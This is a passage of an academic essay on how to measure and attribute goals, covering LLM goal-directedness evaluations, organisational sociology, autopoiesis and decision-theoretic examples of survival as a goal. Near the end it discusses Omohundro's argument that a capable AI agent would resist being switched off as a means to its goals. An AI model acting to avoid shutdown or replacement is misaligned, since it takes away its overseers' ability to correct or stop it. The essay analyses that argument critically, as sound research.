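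Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. The best hypothetical policy also goes towards it with probability 0.8, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choice is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that goes either way equally often scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, although one can add a minus sign to the second score to mark the difference.

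If the utility function is unknown, one can take the highest score over all utility functions of some chosen variables, such as where the mouse ends up. This avoids the triviality problem only if those variables exclude the system's own actions, since otherwise every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

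In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area in a windy grid next to a cliff. When they enlarged the area from one square to up to four squares along each edge, the agent's score for the real goal fell, because more policies now succeeded and success was weaker evidence of trying. But when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so an observer without access to the real reward would have wrongly concluded that only those squares were its goal.

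The measure also does not reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. If the Bosnian campaign affects the warehouse's solvency only through market share, the firm will score at least as high for market share as for solvency. To discover that market share was only a means, one would need an experiment like Kenton's, which breaks the connection between the two.

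In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise a problem like that of Scheffler's cat. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, nothing it does affects whether it gets any, so its score for cheese is zero. But no mouse could score higher in that maze, so a zero doesn't show that this mouse isn't looking for cheese. One could learn more by putting cheese in the maze and watching again.

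### What the measures find in language models

A low score may only mean that a system lacks the necessary skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

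Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, a model's full abilities would produce one of 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, and used its errors to simulate the tower it should be able to build.

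Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. The length of the text the models had to process did not explain the drop.

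The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and mostly also on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the measure reflects a property of the models and not just of one task. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

These were small tasks in a single artificial environment, with models that several newer generations have since replaced. Everitt and colleagues also left out "thinking" models, which often invented the environment's replies. The score measures only effort towards a goal the experimenters chose. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be consistently pursuing brevity. Similarly, the sales representative in Sarajevo might score poorly on market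 share but very well on her bonus.

A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), checked an agent's abilities and then varied its surroundings. Changes that left the task equally difficult had little effect on the agent, and it also handled instrumental goals. But harder tasks and irrelevant goal-like cues did affect it. The study also tested whether information about the goal could be read from the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned about what to do.

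Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, but the classifier did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognisable trace. This result is only weak evidence against the 2026 study's method, because goals are hard to detect in raw weights and that study examined activity instead.

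They have a better argument in the example of a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow. The mouse reliably finds cheese, but its brain may not distinguish cheese from other yellow things. What it is looking for depends partly on which things around it are yellow.

### What the choice of variables leaves open

In all three tests, someone has to decide what to measure. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether their procedure labels something a decision or a goal depends on what else is in the model. If the observer leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the mouse's position becomes its final goal.

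The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of such a program shows two agents, one whose goal is to follow the predictions and another whose goal is to make them accurate. A coarser model shows one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate. But their procedure mistakenly merges two agents into one when the agents share a goal.

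Even with the variables fixed, one can always describe a goal more finely. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still go for cheese it could only eat later. An experimenter can answer any one of these questions by separating the possibilities, for instance by feeding the mouse first, but there is always a finer description that no one has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

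That conclusion seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who use the same frame can't both be right if they disagree about a train's speed. Similarly, two observers who choose the same variables and the same boundary should get the same result from Kenton's experiment, and neither can make the rock move when the pipe gets wider. An observer who draws the boundary around the thermostat finds no agent, while one who includes its designers finds an agent, but both agree about what would happen if someone replaced the boiler with a cooling machine.

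## What organisations show about the goals of social systems

Firms, charities and universities publish their goals, but sociologists have found many cases in which the published goal explains rather little of what the organisation decides. In those cases an observer has to infer a goal from behaviour, as with a thermostat or a mouse.

### The case for a single goal

Some sociologists made goals part of the definition of an organisation. Peter Blau and Richard Scott (1962) distinguished formal organisations by the fact that people set them up expressly to achieve certain goals. Amitai Etzioni (1964) defined organisations as social units formed to pursue specific goals. These definitions separate a firm from a family or a neighbourhood, which are not founded for a specific purpose. But they concern how an organisation begins, and its founding goal may have little influence on its decisions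 forty years later. Kühl notes that Scott later called his own definition somewhat misleading.

A goal at the top of an organisation can explain decisions lower down if a chain of ends and means connects them. In *Strategy is Structure*, Kühl (2023) gives the example of managers who want to reduce costs and therefore decide to cut the production reject rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The lower reject rate is a means for the executives but a goal for the production manager, who has to find her own means to it. Kühl adds that a goal can guide such a search only if people can tell whether they have met it. Someone therefore has to specify what the organisation should achieve, how much of it, by when, where, and who is responsible.

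The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2001 that a firm should have only one objective, to maximise its long-run market value. His reason, quoted by Valentinov, Roth and Pies in *Social Goals in the Theory of the Firm* (2021), was that it is "logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension" at once. Suppose a firm's directors tell the sales director to get both the highest possible market share in Bosnia and the highest possible margin. A price cut would raise the market share and lower the margin, so she can't tell from her instructions whether to make it.

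Jensen's logical point doesn't show that a firm's single objective should be market value. He accepted that a firm could set a rate of exchange between its aims, for instance by counting a point of market share as worth two points of profit margin, and then maximise the combination. The combination would be a single objective other than market value. Logic requires only a ranking, and Jensen needed a separate economic argument, about when the pursuit of market value benefits society as a whole, to choose one. He was also recommending how to run a firm, and many firms may be run quite differently.

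### Kühl's catalogue

Kühl has collected evidence that organisations often have conflicting goals. A prison workshop, for example, has to give inmates useful work and also cover its costs. A locksmithing order that involves difficult computer programming might pay well, but the instructors would do most of the work and few inmates would take part. A city theatre could fill its seats by buying in *The Lion King*, but it also has the task of promoting new art.

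Jensen would presumably advise the prison to decide how much money a month of useful work is worth. Kühl grants that organisations sometimes succeed in ranking their goals, but he repeats Luhmann's objection that an organisation that ranked its goals throughout would suit only a much simpler environment than its real one. Universities have long lived with the conflict between teaching and research, and Kühl thinks such conflicts give organisations some of their autonomy.

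Other goals are *too vague to guide action*. A manager can't use "the customer is king" to decide what to do when pleasing a customer would harm the staff. A vague goal can still win approval outside the organisation, and it leaves people free to change their plans. But almost any decision is compatible with it, so it can't explain why they made a particular one.

Organisations also *replace their goals*. Nokia made rubber boots long before it made mobile phones. In the late nineteenth century, the United States set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to break the power of a few railway magnates. Lorries and cars did more than the commission to break that power, because they took over much of the railways' business. The commission then took on other tasks, such as setting freight rates for lorries, and lasted until 1995.

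Sometimes *means become ends*. Armies acquired heavy tank units to fight opponents of similar strength, but Kühl describes how they can come to see these units as something an army has to have, even when its usual opponents are terrorists. People in organisations rarely notice such changes because they happen in small steps.

Finally, people *invent goals afterwards*. Kühl cites a remark by the management writer Gary Hamel that consultants and business professors recognise a strategy only once it has succeeded. Luhmann's theory suggests one reason this is so common. Grothe-Hammer (2022) writes in *The Communicative Constitution of the World* that anything people do in an organisation, even coming late to work, can count as a decision once somebody makes an issue of it. People then have to give reasons for things they may never have deliberately chosen.

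These findings don't all count equally against explaining decisions by goals. A goal that directors drop may have guided everything they did until then. When a means becomes an end, the organisation still has a goal, though not the one in its founding documents. Conflicting goals can each explain some decisions, but they don't explain why one goal takes priority over another. Only a goal invented after a decision completely fails to explain it, and even that goal can become a premise for the next decision. For example, if a firm decides after a consulting project that the project's official purpose was to identify training needs, it may well buy training.

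Kühl complains that believers in the single-goal model explain away every exception as bad management. If an organisation outlives its goal, they blame its supervisors for not closing it, and if it has two conflicting goals, they want to split it in two. This is a fair objection to the model as a description, but the model could still be good advice even though few organisations follow it.

### The polio foundation

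The best-known case of a replaced goal is that of an American health charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin D. Roosevelt created in January 1938. Baghdady and Maddock, in *Marching to a Different Mission*, quote its mission as "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against polio. The foundation paid for research with small donations from the public, collected in a campaign called the March of Dimes.

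In 1955, after field trials with nearly two million children, researchers showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked. According to *Remembering Polio*, the United States had fewer than 6,000 cases in 1957 and only 121 in 1964.

The sociologist David Sills published his study of the foundation, *The Volunteers*, in 1957. A 1958 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, also titled *The Volunteers*, reports that Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research and the American Institute of Public Opinion supported the study. Sills mainly studied the local branches and their unpaid members rather than the foundation's scientific record. He examined how volunteers had joined, what they did, what satisfaction they got from the work and how they saw the organisation. He was especially interested in how members help shape an organisation's character and decide its future. His last chapter discusses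 what happens to an organisation that has achieved its purpose.

In 1958 the foundation extended its work to birth defects and arthritis. It didn't drop polio at once. A photograph from VCU Libraries shows a man collecting for the March of Dimes with a sign that lists "birth defects, arthritis, and polio". The foundation later also worked on the care of premature babies, and it still exists.

Kühl argues that if organisations were only instruments for achieving their purposes, this one should have dissolved. He thinks it survived because it was very good at raising money and had a very well-known name.

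The dates complicate the story in two ways. Sills's book appeared before the foundation turned to birth defects, so it can't be evidence of how the foundation made that decision. Kühl himself criticises textbooks for retelling the study without mentioning what the foundation did in the following fifty years. The foundation also took on new diseases when its original task was nearly, but not quite, finished. Mawdsley (2016) describes how few teenagers sought the vaccine once it was available, and how Elvis Presley fan clubs could get a signed photograph by proving that all their members had had it.

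### Simon's constraints

In "On the Concept of Organizational Goal" (1964), Herbert Simon kept the word "goal" but gave up the idea of one goal per organisation. His example was finding the cheapest diet that meets a person's nutritional needs. We could call saving money the goal and nutrition a constraint. But we could equally look for the most nutritious diet within a budget, and then money would be the constraint. Simon concluded that a decision usually has to satisfy a set of requirements, and that the whole set is best regarded as the goal.

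We can describe the firm in Bosnia in the same alternative ways. Suppose it can reach a market share of 8.5 percent with a margin of 5 percent, and each further percentage point of margin lowers its share by half a point. A better warehouse would add half a point of share at every margin.

| Rule | Old warehouse | Better warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share with a margin of at least 5 | Share 8.5, margin 5 | Share 9, margin 5 |
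| Highest margin with a share of at least 8.5 | Share 8.5, margin 5 | Share 8.5, margin 6 |
| Any plan with a share of at least 8 and a margin of at least 5 | Any margin from 5 to 6 | Any margin from 5 to 7 |

The first two rules lead to the same decision with the old warehouse, so that decision can't show whether share or margin was the goal, but they lead to different decisions with the better warehouse. Simon's point is therefore strongest for a single decision. Watching what a firm does when its opportunities improve can sometimes show which requirement it wants to exceed and which it only wants to meet.

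The third rule is closest to what Simon had in mind. It leaves several plans open, and the firm's choice may depend on which department does the searching. If the sales department starts with the lowest margin and tries higher ones, the first acceptable plan it finds has a margin of 5. If the finance department starts with high margins and works down, it stops at 6 with the old warehouse. Both departments accept the same constraints, so to explain the decision we also need to know how the firm divides its work.

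Simon defined a goal as a value that people use as a premise in a decision, and a motive as whatever leads them to accept that premise. Luhmann used the same idea of a premise to attribute purposes to organisations whose members don't share them. Simon's distinction also explains how profit can matter to a firm when few of its employees think about it. Profit affects most employees' decisions only indirectly, for example as a limit on costs.

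One can restate a set of constraints as a preference by giving a utility of 1 to every plan that meets all of them and 0 to every other plan. This works as long as some plan is acceptable. But if a new competitor takes so much business that no plan gives the firm both an 8 percent share and a 5 percent margin, every plan scores 0 and the function ranks them equally. The directors would then argue about which requirement to relax, and the function doesn't represent that argument.

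### Cyert and March's bargains

Richard Cyert and James March made such arguments the centre of *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They held that only individuals have goals, but that a theory of a firm's decisions needs some equivalent for the firm. In their account, a firm is a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers, customers and others who want different things from it. These members bargain with one another, and the firm's goals are the terms on which they agree to cooperate.

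Members of the coalition settle some of these bargains with money, but they also ask for commitments about policy. A sales director may accept a smaller budget in return for a promise that the firm will stay in Bosnia. Budgets and precedents keep the terms fairly stable, so people don't have to renegotiate everything each year.

The agreement rarely removes the conflict. Cyert and March thought firms manage the conflict by letting each department deal with its own part of the problem, accepting results that are good enough, and attending to different goals at different times. In good years, firms also give members of the coalition more than is needed to keep them, which Cyert and March called *organisational slack*. In bad years, firms can cut this excess before anyone leaves.

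A bargain is harder to restate as a preference than a set of constraints is. Suppose three directors vote on the Bosnian campaign and rank the options like this:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Price cut | Advertising | No campaign |
| Finance | Advertising | No campaign | Price cut |
| Personnel | No campaign | Price cut | Advertising |

Two of a board's three directors prefer a price cut to advertising, two prefer advertising to no campaign, and two prefer no campaign to a price cut. Each director has a transitive ranking, but the majority preference is cyclic, so no utility function over the three options can represent it. The board's decision may depend on which pair it votes on first.

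Bargaining can sometimes fix this. If the directors can compensate each other in a common currency, such as money for their departments, they can choose the option with the highest total value to the three of them. Ranking options by their totals gives a transitive order, but that order depends on who is in the coalition and may change when a director leaves. Promises about policy are also harder to add up than money.

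Economists had doubted whether they needed this much detail. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon quotes Edward Mason, who in 1952 reviewed research on firms' behaviour and was not confident that it served economic analysis much better than the old picture of a firm as a single entrepreneur. Mason may have been right about questions such as how a tax affects the price of bread, where differences between bakeries may not matter. But the old picture leaves out most of what we want to know when we ask why one firm went to Bosnia and not to Croatia.

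### Goals that society sets for firms

Jensen's critics want firms to aim at more than profit, and they count the interests of employees and customers, environmental protection and even political responsibilities among a firm's legitimate goals. Valentinov and colleagues suggest that each side is right under different conditions. In their view, maximising profit helps a firm simplify a complex environment, which works as long as the environment's risks don't threaten the firm's survival. When they do, the firm has to consider more than profit.

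This compromise is sensible, but directors have to choose their goals before they know which risks will materialise. For example, a firm that ignores the state of its river until the fish die will learn too late which of the two conditions it was in.

In *Organisation and Function*, Roth and Valentinov (2026) think that people who want to give organisations new social goals often confuse an organisation's *performance* with its *function*. Performance, a term they take from Luhmann, is what an organisation does for other systems, as when a hospital meets a ministry's demands. Function is what it contributes to society as a whole. They follow Luhmann in treating organisations as systems of decisions, and deny that organisations are goal-directed actors.

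Roth and Valentinov's account of the function of organisations starts from the separate codes that Luhmann ascribed to society's large subsystems. These codes share no common scale, so legality can't be weighed against profit, or truth against political support. A hospital still has to decide whether to treat a patient who can't pay. By deciding, it turns a clash of standards into a choice between definite options and creates new choices, such as who will bear the cost. Roth and Valentinov call the supply of such options *alternativity*, and they hold that the function of organisations is to both reduce and reproduce it. A choice between a kilo of gold and a kilo of silver wouldn't count as a real decision for them, because the price settles it.

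Jensen thinks a firm without a common scale should adopt one, whereas these two systems theorists think organisations are necessary because society doesn't have one.

From this they infer that outside pressure will usually change an organisation's performance but not its function. They also warn about what could happen if the pressure did change the function. A university that promises excellent research, new businesses, political relevance and social inclusion may leave scholars unsure how it judges research. If universities all adopted the government's priorities, they would offer fewer alternatives to those priorities. And if a state persuaded firms to pursue public purposes, it would lose its grounds for taxing them differently from charities. The last warning seems exaggerated, because states also tax wages and sales, and these firms would still pay wages and make sales.

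Roth and Valentinov support these claims with illustrations, not data. They also use "function" in two ways. All organisations share the function of providing alternatives, so it can't explain why one firm wants 8.5 percent of a market, which was Mayntz's objection to Luhmann's account of purposes. But they also say that corporations have an economic function and universities a scientific and educational one. We can infer more about what a particular organisation will do from its function in this narrower sense, but that function is also easier to change. Kühl borrows Luhmann's example of a printing company that becomes a foundation for converting unbelievers to Christianity. The polio foundation changed much less, since it went on raising money to protect children's health.

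### What a case study can establish

A single case is enough to refute a universal claim. The Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, refutes the claim that organisations exist only as long as they have their original goals to pursue. A researcher with access to minutes and letters can also find out whether a goal came before or after the decision it justifies, which statistics on profits or survival rarely show.

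A single case can't show how common something is, and researchers are more likely to write about a charity that outlived its purpose than about a committee that built its bridge and disbanded. Kühl's research on failed Olympic bids avoids some of this bias. Five German cities competed to host the 2012 Games, and each had an organisation to prepare its bid. All five bids failed, and some of the organisations carried on with new purposes, such as promoting sport in the city. Kühl chose the organisations because they had bid, not because they had survived, so they are slightly better evidence of how often organisations outlive a failure. But there were only five, and the German Olympic committee refused to cooperate with the study.

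It is also hard to tell from a case which goal an organisation had. The polio vaccine was a little like the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues make a mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If the foundation raised money only to defeat polio, it should have lost interest in raising money as polio disappeared, but it didn't. Its goal may have changed, or it may have cared about children's health all along and treated polio as the most urgent threat. The volunteers may have valued working together, or the staff may have wanted to keep their jobs. (Whether the foundation's survival could itself have been the goal is a separate problem.) To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what else the foundation considered in the 1950s and whether anyone proposed closing it.

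Researchers can also get a case wrong. Kühl uses the example of a small group near Chicago whose leader predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954. Leon Festinger and his colleagues, who had joined the group under cover, reported that when no flood came, the leader announced that the group's light had saved the world, and its members then began seeking converts. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from archived papers that the group soon broke up and stopped recruiting, and that the observers had influenced its behaviour. If he is right, one of the most famous examples of a group outliving the failure of its purpose is mistaken.

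## Whether self-maintenance is a goal

When an organisation outlives its purpose, as the polio foundation did, its continued existence does not show that survival was its goal. A committee set up to build a bridge can go on meeting for years after the bridge is finished because each meeting sets the date of the next, even if no member cares whether the committee exists. The same problem arises with living things, since all of them maintain themselves for as long as they live.

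### The case that living systems have no purpose

Maturana and Varela, the biologists who introduced autopoiesis, denied that it gives living things a goal. Their *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) treats a living thing as a kind of machine and compares it with devices that hold some variable steady. The variable a cell holds steady is its own organisation, the network of processes through which its components produce one another.

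This sounds like a feedback loop with survival as its reference value. Yet in the chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy* they conclude that living systems are "purposeless systems". (Biologists use *teleonomy* for the apparent purposes of organisms, without implying that any special force is at work.)

They argue that an explanation of a cell has to state how its components interact, so that each state of the cell follows from the one before. Someone who thinks that a bacterium makes an enzyme in order to digest sugar is considering two moments together and using the later one to explain the earlier, but the bacterium only goes from one state to the next.

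Purposes also depend on the context in which an observer places a system. A brewer can say that yeast is for making alcohol, which treats the yeast as part of a brewery that takes in sugar and produces alcohol. Maturana and Varela allow such descriptions, and think that mentioning a machine's purpose helps a listener imagine how it works. But by choosing a suitable context, an observer can describe any predictable process as having a purpose, so such descriptions don't distinguish living things from other systems. Likewise, they think an embryo is a complete living system at every moment, and that only an observer who has the adult in mind sees it as unfinished.

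This shows that biologists can explain how a cell works without mentioning purposes, but not that the cell has none. Rosenblueth and colleagues also explained the torpedo's turns by present causes alone, and they took this as an account of its purpose, not as a reason to deny that it had one. By the same argument, people would have no purposes either, since their brains also go from one state to the next. Maturana and Varela mention themselves as organisms that seem able to set a purpose in advance, and in the introduction they state theirs, which is to understand the organisation of living systems.

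The definition of autopoiesis gives a better reason to deny that self-maintenance is a goal. A living system subordinates all its changes to maintaining its organisation, because a system whose changes did anything else would lose the organisation that makes it a unit. Every living system therefore maintains itself, even though "subordinates" again sounds like a reference to a goal. Similarly, everyone who finishes a marathon has kept moving as far as the line, but finishing need not have been everyone's goal, since one runner may only have been trying to keep up with a friend.

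Varela later changed his mind. He and Weber rejected the custom of treating an organism's purposes as added by the observer, and relied on the argument from precariousness instead. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) objects that autocatalysis, in which a reaction's products speed up the reaction, also meets the definition of autopoiesis but has no purpose. This objection seems hasty, because autopoiesis requires a system to produce its own boundary, and molecules reacting in a flask do not make the flask. Another objection is that such theories do not identify who ultimately benefits from self-maintenance. For a bacterium the obvious answer is the bacterium, but the committee's survival might benefit its paid secretary, its members or nobody.

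### Luhmann on survival

Sociologists before Luhmann often explained an institution by its contribution to a society's survival. *Funktion und Gesellschaft* (Schwinn 1995) describes why Luhmann thought this kind of explanation worked better in biology. Organisms die, and a donkey can't turn into a snake, so a biologist can usually tell whether an organism has survived. But a social order can change profoundly without anyone being able to tell when the old system ended and a new one began. If the bridge committee gradually turns into the organiser of a summer festival, for example, it is hard to tell whether the committee has survived.

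A social system also rarely depends on one particular contribution. If the committee loses its grant from the town, it can find money elsewhere or change what it needs, for instance by meeting in somebody's kitchen. "Survival" therefore covers so many different futures that it gives the members very little guidance.

In his 1968 book, Luhmann criticised the idea that a system's purpose is to survive, partly because it gives no usable standard for decisions. Yet he continued to define functions by the problems a system faces in continuing to exist. The two positions are compatible. As Mayntz explains in *Zweckbegriff und Systemrationalität*, Luhmann regarded setting a purpose as one solution to the problem of survival, and a sensible one only in certain environments. Making survival itself the purpose would only restate the problem.

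One can also study how something solves a problem without assuming that it wants to. An engineer can compare how arches and cables keep a bridge standing without supposing that the bridge is trying to stand. Mayntz's objection that Luhmann had to postulate a striving for survival therefore seems only partly right. Comparing solutions doesn't require postulating a striving, but explaining why the committee looked for a new source of money probably does, and that striving may be the secretary's rather than the committee's.

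Schwinn points out a different problem. The search for functional equivalents has no natural end, so Luhmann ended it by asking which solutions fit together well enough to keep a system stable in a changing environment. Survival is then a criterion the researcher uses to limit the search, not a goal of the system.

Luhmann's later theory assumes even less. In a lecture published in English as *System as Difference*, Luhmann (2006) describes a system as a chain of operations of a single type, each leading to another. In social systems the operation is communication, which either continues or stops. The system needs no particular structure to remain the same system, and Luhmann remarks that death is no longer part of the account when one moves from biology to society.

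When Luhmann says that "Life must live on", he means that life could not form a system at all unless one operation led to the next, though the sentence could be read as a statement of life's purpose. Elsewhere in the lecture he explains what a system needs "if the system is to continue to exist", and adds that this "if" is not unimportant. The "if" makes survival a condition, which need not be anyone's goal. For example, if a committee is to continue, someone must call another meeting, even when no member wants one.

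### Does continuing have a direction?

One can argue from Luhmann's temporal account that self-maintenance is not a goal. In that account, having a goal means distinguishing a present state from a future one and preferring the future one. A system that continues stays in the state of existing, and once it stops, there is no system left to be in any other state. It therefore has no second state to move towards, which a goal would require.

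Villalobos and Ward (2015) make a related argument in *Living Systems* by comparing a drawn arrow with a circle. The arrow has a beginning, an end and a direction, while the circle has none of these. The swimming bacterium is like the circle, because its movements change what it senses and what it senses changes how it moves. An observer may call the sensing the beginning and the movement the end, but could just as well do the reverse. The loop includes both the cell and the water, and nothing in it makes one part the target of the others. In their view, calling the bacterium directed towards sugar depends on the observer, just as calling a moving object "approaching" depends on where the speaker is standing.

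Their opponents in the *enactive* tradition, which includes Weber and Varela, hold that such a loop gives a cell a perspective from which sugar is good and other things don't matter. Villalobos and Ward reply that many lifeless things also respond to some parts of their surroundings but not others. A candle flame needs oxygen and doesn't use argon, but nobody concludes that oxygen is valuable to the flame. Similarly, hot water takes up substances from tea leaves but not from the tea bag.

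These examples are convincing, but the circle doesn't rule out a direction. A thermostat is also part of a circle, in which the sensor affects the boiler, the boiler affects the room and the room affects the sensor. A description of it could start at any point. Yet the room warms from 17 degrees to 20, and the thermostat does nothing to bring it back to 17. A goal's direction depends on the values of a variable, not on the order of causes around the loop. Villalobos and Ward could accept this, because they claim only that a closed loop is not enough to direct a system towards anything.

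The argument from Luhmann also leaves out systems under threat. A firm close to bankruptcy may keep trading or be liquidated. Although the firm will never be in a state of not existing, the difference between these two futures can still guide what its directors do, just as the difference between keeping and losing market share can.

For a system to have a goal, a threat to it must change what it does, as happens with the bacterium but not the candle flame. It is not enough that the system could either persist or be destroyed, since that is also true of a vase at the edge of a shelf.

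Even so, the bacterium responds to chemical concentrations and cannot respond to the prospect of its own death as such. The reply from threatened systems therefore supports the claim that the bacterium's behaviour has a direction, but leaves open whether it is directed towards survival or towards something that usually accompanies survival. The firm's directors can read a forecast of its insolvency, so there is less doubt about what the firm's behaviour is directed towards.

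### Final goal, means or precondition

In a decision problem, an agent may want survival for its own sake, want it as a means to something else, or simply need it in order to have any preferences. These three roles can lead to different choices.

Suppose a small company earns 1 unit of profit a month and survives each month with probability 0.9. It gets the first unit for certain, the second with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.81, and so on. Its expected total is

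1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A company that earns y a month and survives each month with probability s expects a total profit of y/(1 − s). If it earns 1 a month and survives with probability 0.9, it expects 10. Suppose better locks and more insurance would lower its monthly profit to 0.6 but raise its chance of survival to 0.95. It would then expect 0.6/0.05 = 12. A company that cares only about total profit will therefore give up 0.4 a month to survive longer, and will choose the safer plan as long as that plan earns more than 0.5 a month.

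Now a competitor offers 15 units if the company closes at once.

| What the company cares about | Ordinary plan | Safer plan | Close for 15 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 10 | 12 | 15 | Close |
| Months of existence | 10 | 20 | 0 | Safer plan |
| Profit per month while it exists | 1 | 0.6 | No value | Ordinary plan |

A company that cares about total profit treats survival as a means and will accept an offer to close if closing pays better, while a company whose overriding final goal is survival will refuse any offer. Without such an offer, both would choose the safer plan, so seeing them buy locks would not show which goal each company had.

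The company in the last row has preferences only about the months in which it exists. If it closes at once, there are no such months to average over, so it can't rank the offer. It also spends nothing on survival, although it must exist to have preferences. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar distinction for people. Someone may want to be free of toothache next week if she is alive, but this desire gives her no reason to stay alive. Williams called the desires that do give such a reason *categorical*.

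People can also have preferences about a world without them, as they do when they make a will. A person must exist to form a preference but need not exist when it is satisfied. An agent therefore does not automatically prefer the things it needs in order to have preferences, such as its own existence.

Survival can be a final goal without overriding everything else. Suppose each month of existence is worth w units to the company, on top of its profit. The safer plan is then worth 20 × (0.6 + w) = 12 + 20w, and the company refuses 15 units only if w exceeds 0.15. With w = 0.1, the plan is worth 14, so the company accepts the 15 units even though it values its existence for its own sake.

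Refusing an offer can be equally misleading. The company that wants only profit would refuse 11 units, because it expects 12 from the safer plan. To find w, one would have to raise the offer until the company accepted, and know everything else it cares about. It would help to separate survival from profit, as Kenton and colleagues separate cheese from position. If someone guaranteed the owners the same stream of profit whether or not the company existed, a company that wanted only profit would stop buying locks.

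### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro thought that almost any capable artificial agent would come to treat survival as a means to its goals. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), he imagines a robot that cares only about winning at chess. It can't win if somebody switches it off, so a robot that can work this out will try to stay on, although nobody gave it the goal of survival. Omohundro used the word *drive* for a tendency that such systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

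The argument works like the profit example, with chess games in place of profit. To have a reason to protect itself, the robot has to care about what happens later, and its own existence has to make the results it wants more likely. It also has to understand this and be able to protect itself in a way that gains more than it loses. A robot that cares only about winning today's game doesn't meet the first condition, so it has no reason to protect itself after the game. Rohin Shah's twitching robot, which maximises a utility function over its own movements, may not meet it either.

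The reason for survival also disappears if something else would produce more. Suppose the system with an expected total yield of 12 units could hand over to a successor that yields 1.5 units a period and survives each period with probability 0.9. The successor's expected total yield is 1.5/0.1 = 15 units, so a system whose only goal is total yield should let the successor replace it.

Omohundro's conclusion is plausible for agents that meet the conditions, but it makes survival an instrumental goal and gives no reason to think that such an agent ultimately wants to maintain itself. It also does not apply to the bacterium, which does not reason that it must survive in order to do something else.

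### Rewards for returning to a set point

Theories of animal learning connect survival with preferences in another way. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed *homeostatic reinforcement learning* in 2014 to explain why food rewards a hungry animal more than a full one, and why learning from rewards tends to keep the body's internal conditions stable.

Let H_t be the animal's internal state at time t, with quantities h_{i,t} such as temperature and blood sugar, and let h_i\* be the set point of each. The animal's *drive* is its distance from the set points:

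D(H_t) = (Σ_i |h_i\* − h_{i,t}|ⁿ)^{1/m},

where n and m determine how strongly larger deviations count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r_t = D(H_t) − D(H_{t+1}).

For a single quantity with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the deviation. If a rat is 3 units short of energy, a meal of 1 unit lowers its drive from 9 to 4, so the reward is 5. The same meal gives a reward of 3 to a rat 2 units short and 1 to a rat 1 unit short. A rat already at its set point gets a reward of −1, because the meal takes it past the set point.

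Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises discounted rewards of this kind also minimises its discounted deviations. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than 1, the total over an endless future is

D(H₀) − (1 − γ) × [D(H₁) + γD(H₂) + γ²D(H₃) + …].

The animal can't change its starting state, so it does best by minimizing the sum in brackets. This result depends on leaving the discount out of the reward. If the reward were D(H_t) − γD(H_{t+1}), it would be one of the safe bonuses of Ng and colleagues and would supply no goal.

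The theory also explains some behaviour that counteracts a deviation before it happens. Alcohol injections cool rats, and if the same cue comes before every injection, rats learn to counteract the cooling when they notice the cue. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern in a simulation, where the early response is worth learning because it keeps the later deviation small.

This gives an animal goals that usually keep it alive, but survival is not one of them. If a rat's rewards stop when it dies, its total reward is the same as if it had lived on with its deviation frozen at the last value, because every later reward would have been zero. A rat that dies instantly at its set points therefore scores as well as one that stays at them forever. One could add a large penalty for death, but nothing in the theory determines how large it should be. The set points presumably lie where they do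 because animals with very different ones left fewer descendants.

### From persistence to preference

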